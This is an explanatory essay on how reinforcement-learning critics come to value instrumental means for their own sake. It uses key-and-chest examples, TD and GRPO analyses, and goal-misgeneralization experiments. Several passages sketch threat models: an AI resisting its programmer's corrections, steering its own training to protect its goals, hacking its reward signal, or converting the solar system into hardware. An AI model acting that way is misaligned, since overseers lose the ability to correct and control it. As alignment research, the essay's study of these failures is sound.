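# How Instrumental Goals Enter a Learned Value Function and Distort Behaviour

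## Reward, value, and when valuing a means is a mistake

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the training process gives the agent at each step, and it defines success in training. Developers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, chatbots. Most of what such an agent has to do brings no reward by itself. A chess program may get its reward only for winning, but it still has to choose between positions in the middle of the game. Many agents therefore learn both how to act and how to estimate how good each situation is, where "good" means that reward is likely to follow.

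Philosophers have long distinguished ends, which people want for their own sake, from means, which people want because of what they lead to. Writers on AI usually call these terminal and instrumental goals. An agent's value estimates don't separate the two, since a useful step and the goal it serves can both get a high score. This is harmless as long as the step leads to reward. But if the step keeps its high score after it stops being useful, or if training treats the score itself as a reward, the agent may pursue the step for its own sake. "Value leakage" is a convenient name for this, though not an established one. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a different effect, in which steering a language model towards one human value, such as achievement, also raises others, such as power.

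### A key, a chest and a discount

An agent is in a room with a key on the floor and a locked chest in the corner. It can pick up the key, open the chest once it has the key, or wait. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives any reward.

The usual formal model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) gives as a list of five items, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, where a state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The room's three states are the start, holding the key, and the chest standing open. A is the set of actions. P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and in this room every action works. R is the reward function. γ is the discount, a number that a reward is multiplied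 by for each step the agent has to wait for it. Here it is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, in practice usually a neural network. The value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. Computing it doesn't require adding up whole futures. As *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) sets out, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which in a room without chance reduces to:

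V(state) = reward for the next step + γ × V(next state)

Suppose the agent follows the sensible policy of fetching the key and then opening the chest. Opening the chest earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No further reward can follow, so the open-chest state has a value of 0. Holding the key is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the start is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. All the value is therefore in the two states that come before the reward.

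These values depend on the agent's policy as well as on the room. If the agent opened the chest only half the time once it had the key, and otherwise waited, holding the key would be worth about 0.91. If it never opened the chest, holding the key would be worth nothing. Single actions can be valued the same way. From the start, picking up the key is worth 0.9, while waiting one step and then picking it up is worth 0.81, so an agent that takes the action with the higher value picks up the key.

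An agent in training must estimate these figures. In actor-critic methods, a common family, the actor is the policy and the critic is the learned part that estimates the value function. After each step, the critic compares its old estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The difference is the temporal-difference error, and training uses it to adjust both parts. Suppose the critic already estimates the value of having the key at 1 but still estimates the value of the start at 0.5. The agent picks up the key and receives no reward, but the key's estimated value still makes the error positive: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The critic therefore raises its estimate for the start, and the actor becomes more likely to pick up the key next time.

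So a correct value function has to score means highly. A critic that returned 0 for holding the key, because the key itself gives no reward, would be wrong, since the correct value is 1. An agent that relied on this critic would have no reason at the start to prefer getting the key to doing nothing.

### Should value equal reward?

An easy mistake on this point led to a useful exchange. In March 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes posted *My AGI Threat Model*, a scenario in which a future general AI consists of a learned world model, a planner and a learned value function that reward signals update as the AI runs. One of the two alignment problems he named was that the value function might differ from the reward function. He added that they would certainly differ, because they take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever inputs its programmers connect to it, perhaps only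 whether somebody is pressing a button. The value function takes concepts from the agent's world model, so it can assign a value to the idea that the universe is infinite.

In the comments, Abram Demski, who wrote *Pointing at Normativity*, objected that nobody wants "the value function to equal the reward function". According to Demski, people want the value function to solve the problem that the reward function and the world model together define, meaning it should satisfy the Bellman equation. In the room, holding the key should therefore have a value of 1, even though its reward is 0.

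Byrnes first replied that the answer depends on the agent's design. If a planner plays out whole futures and the value function judges each finished one, Byrnes suggested, the value function should end up as more or less a copy of the reward function. At the other extreme, the agent plays out nothing and the value function judges states one at a time, so it should forecast reward. Byrnes thinks people do both. At first, someone puts on their shoes because they picture eating candy ten minutes from now. After many trips to the shop, they put on their shoes without picturing anything, because the brain has stored the result that good things follow.

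Demski didn't accept the sliding scale. A reward function scores each moment of the imagined trip, with a high score at the candy. A value function gives the whole trip a single score, which must also account for what happens after the imagined part ends, such as the slump that follows the sugar. Demski's other example reverses the one about the key. If an agent gets reward for being high up, a spot near the top of a slide has high reward but low value, since the agent will soon be at the bottom. A planner that could simulate everything and add up the rewards would not need a separate value function.

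Byrnes conceded and changed the post, which now speaks of a difference from the "(sum of the) reward function". Demski was right about the definition, but his objection shows only that value and reward should not be equated. A better version of Byrnes's worry remains, which is that the critic's estimate may differ from the reward that actually follows. Later in the thread Demski proposed, only as a rough direction, that the estimates should be good on average and also never catastrophically bad, or only with very low probability. For means, this second requirement matters more, because a score for keys can be right in every room the agent trained in and wrong in the next one.

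### Two signs of the fault

Valuing a means highly, then, is a mistake if the value persists after the means stops leading to reward, or if the agent's training adds that value to the reward it predicts. A high value alone is not evidence of a mistake.

For the first of these, suppose someone welds the chest shut while the agent watches. The key is now useless, so a correct estimate for fetching it drops from 0.9 to 0. Suppose the agent's estimate stays at 0.9, and the room also holds a coin that takes two steps to collect, gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Going for the coin is worth 0.45 from the start, but the agent fetches the key instead because 0.45 is less than 0.9.

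Rewarding the key as well as the chest can do damage even when the chest still works. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.9 for fetching the key, exactly what fetching it was already worth. Fetching the key is now worth 1.8, with 0.9 received at once and another 0.9 coming from the chest. In a room with nothing else in it, the agent behaves as before. But if the coin gives a reward of 1.5, and so is worth 1.35 from the start, the agent still goes for the key, giving up 1.35 for something the designer values at only 0.9.

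| Estimated worth of fetching the key, from the start | Chest works | Chest shut for good, and the agent has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct critic | 0.9 | 0 |
| Critic with a stale score for the key | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Critic that overrates the chest at 1.2 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Correct critic, under a reward function that adds 0.9 for the key | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The stale critic matches the correct one until the chest changes, so an agent could finish training with every number right and still have the fault. The critic that overrates the chest is wrong from the beginning, but its error depends on the chest and disappears with it, so this is an ordinary forecasting mistake rather than value leakage. The critic in the last row is correct, because 1.8 is the total reward that this reward function will give. The mistake is in the reward function, which has become a proxy for the one the designer meant.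 This case also shows the other sign, since the key still gives reward after the chest has closed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that mix means and ends, and gives an example in which even a slight mixture produces very poor behaviour.

The agent must have seen the weld for this to count as a mistake, because an agent that missed it only has outdated information, and anyone in its position would fetch the key. The test is whether the score changes once the agent has seen the weld. With a learned critic, it may be unclear whether the agent knows about the weld. A network might represent the weld internally while the score that guides its actions stays the same, and whether to say that such an agent "knew" is partly a choice about how to use the word.

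In a larger-scale example from Byrnes, a programmer wants an AI to do what the programmer wants, and the programmer happens to want climate change solved. If training goes perfectly, the AI works on climate change only as a means of doing what the programmer wants. If training goes a little wrong, the AI may want to solve climate change as an end in itself, which gives it a reason to resist the programmer's corrections.

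### Means and ends as separate types

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI alignment, tried to clarify the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In his example, a shopper who wants chocolate pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The shopper puts the keys back and orders a chocolate pizza. Yudkowsky observes that people handle this easily in practice but get confused when they talk about goals in the abstract, partly because English uses "want" for both the chocolate and the keys.

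Yudkowsky's remedy is a small decision system with four parts: possible outcomes, possible actions, a utility function that scores the outcomes, and a table of how probable each outcome is given each action. Suppose someone's sister has pneumonia. Her living scores 1 and her dying scores 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she is given penicillin and 0.3 if she isn't, so these are also the expected utilities of the two actions. The system chooses the action with the higher expected utility, which is giving the drug. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. If the table were revised to show that penicillin caused pneumonia, the expected utility of giving it would fall, but the utility function would not change.

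Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Both are numbers, but like wind speed and temperature, they measure different things. Yudkowsky treats them as separate types in the programming sense, meaning kinds of data that can't be converted into each other. One of his targets is a philosopher who holds that all motives are selfish. When told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky responds with a mock error message, because the philosopher has confused the scores she gives to futures with the scores she gives to actions.

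Reward and value are related in roughly the same way, although reward arrives step by step and Yudkowsky's utility covers a whole outcome. The analogy is imperfect because the Bellman equation adds reward and discounted value together, which it couldn't do if they were wholly incompatible types. But value is computed from reward, never the reverse.

Yudkowsky criticised that direction a week or so later, in *Leaky Generalizations* (2007). Someone who grants that shooting Hitler would have saved many lives may slide into thinking that Hitler's death would have been good in itself. The lives saved then count twice, once as consequences of the shooting and once as the supposed goodness of the death. Yudkowsky calls this double counting, and describes it as "a resonance between the expected utility and the utility". The key example can show the same resonance. If the agent receives a reward of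 0.9 for fetching the key, the act becomes worth 1.8. If a designer then replaced that reward with the new critic's estimate of 1.8, the act would become worth 2.7, although the reward for the chest would still be 1.

Assigning value to means gives an agent a shortcut in planning. Yudkowsky's four-part system doesn't do this, because its actions lead directly to outcomes, but the number of possible action sequences explodes as plans get longer. If having the key leads to an open chest regardless of how the agent got it, the agent can plan how to get the key separately from how to use it. The shortcut works only where that regularity holds. For example, a person who needs to get into a car doesn't rip off the door with a steam shovel, even though that would also open the car.

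Such shortcuts are also hard to write down safely. *Leaky Generalizations* describes a locked box with a million dollars in it and a machine controlled by a dozen keys. Some sequences of key-presses open the box, and a sufficiently wrong one burns the money. A short description of the good sequences has to describe the machine, while a description that mentions only the keys is an enormous table. Some tempting rules fall between these two, such as pressing any one key three times, which works for most keys but fails for the one that burns the money on the first press. A critic that has learned to score keys by how they look, in rooms where every key fitted a chest, has learned a rule of this kind.

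A critic's output doesn't show where each value came from. It returns 1 for the key whether that 1 is a prediction about the chest or a fixed attachment to keys. Yudkowsky fears that the human mind also doesn't strongly separate the two types, and probably doesn't keep the whole history of how its values got there. Byrnes likewise writes that the brain's version of a value function seems to have no built-in distinction between final and instrumental goals. But according to Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, recent work that applies reinforcement learning to decision-making suggests that people may represent both the instrumental expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. (Aronowitz argues that even these two leave something out, since values also show in how a person divides up the possibilities.) Both views can be true, because a brain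 or an artificial agent could compute reward separately and still act on value estimates that no longer track it.

### An older name: subgoal stomp

The worry predates the talk of types. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for a benevolent AI, calls it "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the higher goal, or supergoal, it was meant to serve. In its leading scenario, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to do so and exterminates humanity, presumably including the person who wanted the proof.

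Yudkowsky saw two obvious ways for this to happen. The AI may not look far enough ahead to see what its subgoal will do to its supergoal. This is more a failure of foresight than of valuation, since the AI would stop if it saw the consequences. Or the designers may give the AI a supergoal that was only a subgoal in their own minds. The AI then lacks the context that there must be somebody to report a proof to, and that nobody wants a proof badly enough to kill six billion people for it.

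A later wiki entry, *Subgoal Stomp*, keeps mistaken specification as a cause but replaces the short horizon with a bug in the agent. The designers get the supergoal right, but the bug causes a subgoal to replace it. The human parallel is a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better and, after years of effort, cares only about the money. The entry's example of mistaken specification is a software manager who pays a bonus for finding and fixing bugs, which leads testers and developers to cooperate to produce as many easy bugs as they can. The entry gives "goal displacement" as the more standard term for the whole phenomenon.

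These two forms match the two signs fairly well. The workaholic is still attached to money after the reason for the attachment is gone, and the manager has rewarded a means as though it were an end. The match is loose in one respect, because the manager rewards only the means, while the designer with the key rewards both the means and the end.

The entry also counts human drives such as curiosity and the wish for status as subgoal stomps. These drives once served reproduction, and people now follow them for their own sake. They are stomps only if reproduction is the standard, and few people would want their drives corrected to serve it. Whether valuing a means is a mistake depends on the end we judge it by. For a trained agent, the natural standard is the reward its designers intended.

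One of the smaller variants in the 2001 text resembles the stale critic. When a supergoal changes, the change takes time to reach its subgoals, so some of them may be out of date in the meantime. A footnote gives the example of an AI that has completed a one-time goal. Every action should now have zero desirability, but a few subgoals may still be labelled "valid", and the AI might lock on to those and pursue them. Another variant is habit. Every evening for eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI for the time at some point between 6:22 and 6:53. When the programmer asks at 7:13 one day, the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM".

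Yudkowsky didn't regard this last kind of error as very dangerous. He argued that an AI that understood its supergoal would see that blind habits work against that goal and would try to prevent them, and that such mistakes should appear in harmless forms first. This assumes the AI holds its supergoal as an explicit statement and can check subgoals against it. The agent in the room instead has a critic whose value estimates were learned from past rewards, with no explicit goal to check them against.

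## How a critic trained on correct reward comes to prize a means

Such a critic can overrate the key because of how it learns, even if only the chest has ever given reward.

### How value spreads from the chest to the key

The simplest way to train a critic is to wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted reward that followed each state, and move the critic's estimate for that state towards the total. Liu calls this Monte Carlo value fitting in *3. Actor-Critic Methods*. Temporal-difference learning instead updates the estimate after each step, by adding the temporal-difference error multiplied by a learning rate. The error is r + γV′ − V, where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V and V′ are the critic's estimates for the states before and after the step.

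In the room, every estimate starts at 0, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trip, picking up the key produces no error, since the critic predicted no reward and none came. Opening the chest produces an error of 1, which raises the estimate for holding the key to 0.1, while the estimate for the start stays at 0. On the second trip, picking up the key leads to a state with an estimate of 0.1, so the error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the estimate for the start rises to 0.009. Opening the chest then raises the estimate for holding the key to 0.19.

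| Trips to the chest | Estimate for holding the key | Estimate for the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Correct value | 1 | 0.9 |

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes the same spread in value iteration, a related method that works through a table of all the states. A large reward in one state first raises the value of the states next to it and, after many rounds, the value of states far away.

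The estimate for the start is computed entirely from the estimate for the key, and only the last step connects either of them to the chest's actual reward. If the agent's experience did not include that step, the estimates could be perfectly consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, if the estimates are 5 for the key and 4.5 for the start, the error when the agent picks up the key is exactly 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) demonstrates this in a small problem about when to replace an engine. One combination of state and action was missing from the data, and its estimate was set ten units too high. The other three estimates fit every observed step with no error, although they were off by between 7.36 and 9.00.

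### After the chest is gone

Suppose the critic has learned to value the key at 1, and somebody then takes the chest away. The agent still picks up the key, but the episode ends with no reward. The error is now 0 − 1, so the estimate drops by a tenth, to 0.9. The next visit lowers it to 0.81, and after ten visits it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the developers have switched learning off, as they commonly do before deploying a network, the estimate stays at 1.

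The figure of ten visits assumes that the episode ends once the agent has the key. If the agent can keep holding the key, the next state is again "holding the key", and the update uses the critic's stale estimate for that state. The error is then only 0.9V − V, a tenth of the estimate, so each step removes 1% of the estimate instead of 10%. The estimate takes about 105 steps to fall to 0.35.

The agent corrects its estimate less completely when there is something else to do in the room. Suppose the coin worth 0.45 from the start is back, and the agent always takes the option with the higher estimated value. After six wasted trips, fetching the key still scores 0.48. After the seventh it scores 0.43, and the agent switches to the coin. Temporal-difference learning only changes the estimates for states the agent visits, so the estimate for holding the key then stays at about 0.48, when the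 correct figure is 0. If the coin later shrinks until it is worth only 0.36 from the start, the agent goes back to fetching a useless key. Occasional random exploration would lower the estimate, though slowly.

All of this assumes that the critic gives the same estimate for holding a key whether or not there is a chest in the room. A critic that kept a table, with a separate entry for each case, wouldn't carry the old score over. The entry for the room without a chest would still hold its initial value, because training never included that case. A neural network computes every estimate with the same weights, so it will probably give a room with a key and no chest a score close to that of a room with both, unless training has taught it to score them differently.

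### Ten keys and two chests

Let the agent now hold any number of keys and chests. Each key opens one chest and breaks in the lock, and each open chest gives a reward of 1. Leaving discounting aside, the true value of what the agent holds is the smaller of the two numbers:

V = min(keys, chests)

Suppose training never offers more keys than chests. The number of keys is then always the smaller number, so a critic that counts keys and ignores chests has zero error. Further training in the same rooms will not change it. If the agent later has ten keys and two chests, the critic returns 10 when the correct value is 2.

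The critic is also wrong about what to get next. An eleventh key would raise its estimate by 1 without raising the true value, and a third chest would do the reverse. Given the choice, the agent takes the key. That would have been right in any training room with a spare chest, because the agent was short of keys there.

The error here depends on which rooms the designer included in training. The world hasn't changed, as it did when somebody took the chest away, and the speed of learning doesn't matter. If one training room in a hundred had held ten keys and two chests, the key-counting critic would have been off by 8 in that room. That is an average squared error of 0.64 across all the training rooms, which training could have reduced by making the estimate depend on chests. Researchers have built a maze version of this problem and trained agents in it, and the next section covers that experiment.

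Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), observes that many value functions agree with any given history of rewards and that each extends to new situations in its own way. An agent that loses reward whenever somebody catches it lying could learn to assign a low value to lying, or only to getting caught. Byrnes adds that credit for a reward can go only to concepts the agent already has. If its model of the world contains "key" but nothing like "key with a chest left to open", then "key" gets the credit. Credit can also go to the wrong thing, as when somebody gets punched by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, and is nervous around Jessa from then on.

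This leaves open which of the fitting functions a critic will learn. Towards Keeperhood (2026), in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn* offers a rule of thumb. Training favours functions that predict reward well and are simple for a neural network, and if two predict about equally well, it is more likely to produce the simpler one. By that rule, training should produce the key-counter rather than the correct critic, because the key-counter needs only one quantity, while the correct critic needs two and a comparison. This prediction is uncertain, because what is simple for a network may not look simple to a person. For example, a critic that works from images might respond to small yellow shapes.

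In the main example in Towards Keeperhood's post, unlike the one with the keys, the reward itself is at fault. A hypothetical chatbot is trained on human ratings, with a critic that can read the chatbot's internal beliefs. The critic could learn to favour text that matches what the chatbot believes, which would be honesty, or text that matches what the user believes. The two are about equally complex, but people sometimes mark down a true statement that they think is false, so the second predicts ratings better. Towards Keeperhood expects it to replace the first, and more training makes the problem worse. In the keys example, more of the same training has no effect, because the reward is correct and both functions predict it equally well.

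Byrnes and Towards Keeperhood also differ somewhat on what the result would look like. Byrnes describes value as attaching to concepts, which suggests that one could name what the agent values. Towards Keeperhood says it is quite plausible that the critic ends up as a "messy kludge of patterns" that happens to predict reward and has no tidy human description. If so, "it values keys" would be a rough summary at best. Both argue from how training works, not from measurements of a trained critic, and Towards Keeperhood tells readers to treat the honesty analysis with caution.

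### Search finds what the critic overrates

So far the agent has met overrated situations by accident. An agent that plans will go looking for them.

In Byrnes's picture of a future general AI, the planner builds candidate plans, such as "get the key, then open the chest", from concepts in the world model. The learned value function scores each plan. The agent replaces plans that score poorly and keeps those that score well, which it develops further and acts on.

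This design requires the value function to give means their own scores. *My AGI Threat Model* gives the example of an AI that already values inventing a better microscope and notices that a smaller laser would make one possible. The value function then has to mark the smaller laser as valuable too, or the AI can't treat making one as a problem to work on. As Byrnes puts it in the later post, things that lead to desirable consequences "tend to become themselves desirable".

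A planner usually can't avoid the problem by imagining every plan through to the final reward, because there are too many possible plans. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain of states in which one action out of ten leads onward, the other nine lead to a dead end, and only the last state gives reward. A planner that samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions has about a 63% chance of including the one that stays on the chain. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. Practical systems therefore look only a few steps ahead and use the critic to estimate the rest, so the critic's errors about means affect the choice of plan.

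Suppose the agent with the key-counting critic can carry twelve items, in any mix of keys and chests. The best load is six of each, with a true value of 6. But the critic gives its highest score, 12, to twelve keys and no chests, so the agent picks that load, whose true value is 0, the lowest possible. Choosing a mix at random would average about 2.8. Under the training condition, where keys never outnumber chests, the same planner and critic pick the best load, six of each.

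This can happen even when the critic's errors have no pattern, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that happen to be too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates this bias for two actions whose true values differ by 0.231. If each estimate has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the higher estimate exceeds the better action's true value by 0.18 on average, or 79% of the real difference. The effect almost vanishes at a standard deviation of 0.05, but it grows with the number of options. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate among ten equally good plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and among a thousand it is about 3.2.

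Chang and colleagues found something similar in simulated robots. They started from MR.Q, an agent that acts directly from a learned policy, and added search. At each step the agent simulated sequences of three actions, added up the rewards its model predicted, and used the critic to score the final state. On the Gym benchmark of simulated robots, this cut the average score from 1.46 to 0.67. It also lowered scores on two of the other three benchmarks, one only slightly, and raised them on the third. The critic seems a more likely cause than the world model. With search switched on, the critic's estimates at the end of training were well above the rewards the agent went on to collect in nearly every environment, whereas MR.Q's world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a similar agent that mostly benefits from search.

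The remedy was to train ten critics and use the lowest of their estimates, both in training and in search. The Gym score rose to 1.54, and going back to two critics lowered it by 0.63. Taking the lowest estimate helps where the critics disagree, which they tend to do about unfamiliar actions. It would probably not help with the keys, because ten critics trained in rooms with enough chests could all learn to count keys, and the lowest of ten estimates of 10 is still 10. The experiment shows that search can make a critic's overestimates harmful. It isn't direct evidence of value leakage, because the robots had no means that stopped leading to reward.

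### Does further training correct the critic?

One reply is that a critic that keeps learning will correct its mistakes. *My AGI Threat Model* already assumes such a critic, and Byrnes considers continual learning necessary because the value function starts out random and learning is what shapes the agent's motivation. An overrated means is also fairly easy to correct, because the agent pursues it, doesn't get the expected reward, and lowers its estimate. The agent may never try an underrated option. For a missing chest in a simple room, the reply is mostly right, though the agent wasted seven trips.

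The most obvious limit of this correction is that it comes only after the agent has acted. Seven trips to a useless key do little harm, but another plan may be disastrous the first time the agent tries it. Byrnes thinks the danger is greatest with plans unlike anything the agent has done before, such as killing its operator or hacking its own reward signal. The value function can estimate the value of such a plan only by matching parts of it to parts of old ideas.

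Training also corrects a critic's estimates only for actions that the agent tries. The theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning converges to correct values assume, roughly, that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a real AI which tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so the guarantees don't apply to it. Chang and colleagues' robots had a milder version of this problem. Their critic learned from steps that the search had chosen, but its estimate for each next state assumed that the policy would choose the action there. Because the search kept overriding the policy, the robots rarely tried the policy's actions, and training rarely corrected the estimates that were too high. The overestimation remained after a million steps of training.

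A capable agent might also interfere with the correction of its value function, because keeping its current goals helps it achieve them, almost whatever they are. Byrnes worries that an AI could steer its own thoughts to control what the value function learns. Early in training, Byrnes says, safety depends on the AI being too incompetent to do this. Later it depends on the AI having come to endorse the correction, and Byrnes calls the transition between these stages "terrifying".

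Even a critic that predicted reward with complete accuracy would give a very high score to breaking into the reward system and setting the reward to its maximum, which no designer wants. Byrnes concludes that an update is good if it brings the estimate closer to what the designer intended, and that predicting reward more accurately does not always do this. How long to keep updating is therefore a trade-off, which belongs in the discussion of training methods.

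### Which systems have a critic

How much of this applies to a given AI depends on whether it has a critic, and on what the critic does.

Some systems use the critic to help choose actions while they run. TD-MPC2 and the agents of Chang and colleagues do this, as do DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero, which use a learned value function to score positions in a search tree. If such a critic overrates a means, the error directly affects which actions the search selects, for as long as the system is in use.

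Other systems use a critic only during training. For language models, the usual such method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the critic estimates how much reward the finished answer will get. After training, the model can write answers without the critic, so the critic's faults affect those answers only through the way they shaped the policy.

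A setting called λ controls how much of the critic's error reaches the policy, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains. At λ = 0, an action's mark is the next reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state, minus its estimate for the current state. At λ = 1, the mark is the total discounted reward that actually followed, minus the estimate for the current state, so the critic supplies only a baseline. Suppose the stale critic is used in the room without a chest, where it values the start at 0.9 and holding the key at 1, and the discount is 0.9. At λ = 0, picking up the key gets a mark of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so nothing discourages it. At λ = 1, the mark is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the policy starts to drop the habit at once. For values of λ in between, the mark is −0.9λ.

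Wei and colleagues varied this reliance on the critic in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The actual outcome can count for as little as 0.0045% of the judgement on the first step of a long episode in their most critic-heavy version, and for at least about 51% in their lightest. On a simulated running robot, they measured how closely each method's updates pointed in the direction that would increase reward. Updates that used a critic's estimates of later states pointed further from that direction than updates made with no critic, and those of the critic-heavy version got worse as training went on. Larger batches of data reduce random noise but can't remove this kind of error. Wei and colleagues didn't study means in particular, but their results suggest that the risk can be reduced with little loss in performance, at least in simple control tasks, where using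 the critic only as a baseline scored within 0.004 of the lightest version.

Much language-model training now uses no critic. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did well with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The developers cited memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score.

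Critics may be coming back, however. Wei and colleagues mention several critic-based methods from 2025 and 2026, including VAPO, that performed well against GRPO. In their own tests on command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches, and the methods tied with the largest. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a critic learn from fewer samples, and that "generative" critics, which write text to reach their estimate, improve more with model size than critics that output a number directly. Critics are probably also more appealing for longer tasks, because it is hard to tell from a single score which of an answer's hundreds of steps helped.

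Something like a value function may be present even without a critic. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a result that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. *VIMPO* (2026) builds a training method on this idea. It obtains values from the policy by comparing a text's probability under the model in training with its probability under a frozen earlier copy, and it fixes the scale by requiring the value at the end of an answer to be zero.

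If a model trained without a critic pursues a means for its own sake, the fault must lie in the policy or in the source of its rewards. For many chatbots, that source is a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, which may score a means highly because people do. The policy can have this fault without storing a score for the means. Turner argues that reward in this kind of training strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and that agents are likely to end up pursuing things that accompanied reward in the past. If half the attempts in a group fetch the key and open the chest while the other half wait, GRPO assigns +1 to every step of the successful attempts. That includes picking up the key, so the policy becomes more likely to pick it up.

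The habit can then be harder to lose than a stale estimate. In a room without a chest, every attempt in the group gets a reward of 0. Every reward equals the average, so all the marks are 0 and training changes nothing, however often the agent fetches the key. A coin in the room helps only if the agent goes for it in at least one attempt. If the policy does that 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of sixteen attempts will include such an attempt, and the other 85% will leave the policy unchanged.

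## Experiments in which a means was pursued after it stopped paying

Theory predicts the key-counting critic. Researchers have tested similar predictions on trained agents since 2021, and psychologists have run a similar test on rats since around 1980. They train the agent or animal with a step that leads to reward, then change the setup so that it no longer does, and watch whether the agent or animal keeps taking that step.

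### More keys than chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding experiments on artificial agents. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward defined. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent might start bumping into walls.

One of their tasks, based on an idea of Matthew Barnett's, is a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it walks over. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents saw the maze as an image and learned by PPO. According to an earlier version of the study, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*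 (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, none of which had the test's mix of keys and chests.

In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless (five of the ten in a maze with five chests, for example). Occasionally, an agent with chests still unopened spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The general pattern held across ten random seeds.

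Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't give an average number of surplus keys. Collecting those keys mainly wasted time. The agents trained with a discount of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps would reduce the discounted value of every later chest by about 10%. An agent stuck on the displayed keys opened none of the remaining chests. Average reward was much lower in the test than in training, but this behaviour may not account for the whole drop, because the maximum number of chests an agent could open may also differ between the two kinds of level.

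Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, which gives an agent more chances to make progress, and because the two went together in training. This fits the earlier argument about a critic that counts keys but doesn't confirm it, since the experiment recorded the agents' behaviour but not their critics' estimates.

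### Corners, coins and the critic

Three other tasks in the study produced the same kind of failure:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | Coin at the far right end of the level | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, often missing the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
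| Maze with coloured shapes | Yellow diagonal line | Red diagonal line and yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem |

The key is the only clear case of a means, because it opens a chest wherever the chest is. The corner of the maze did nothing to produce the cheese, which just always lay there. Yellowness was a feature of the goal and not a step towards it. CoinRun is harder to classify, because the agent did get to the coin by moving right. Langosco and colleagues call moving right a directional proxy and reserve "instrumental goals" for the keys.

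In the experiment with the coloured shapes, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials, but this may be partly because it often couldn't see the line. The game shrinks its image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems only about 20% of the time. Still, in the 2021 version of the experiment, agents trained with a yellow gem also preferred colour, choosing a yellow star over a red gem.

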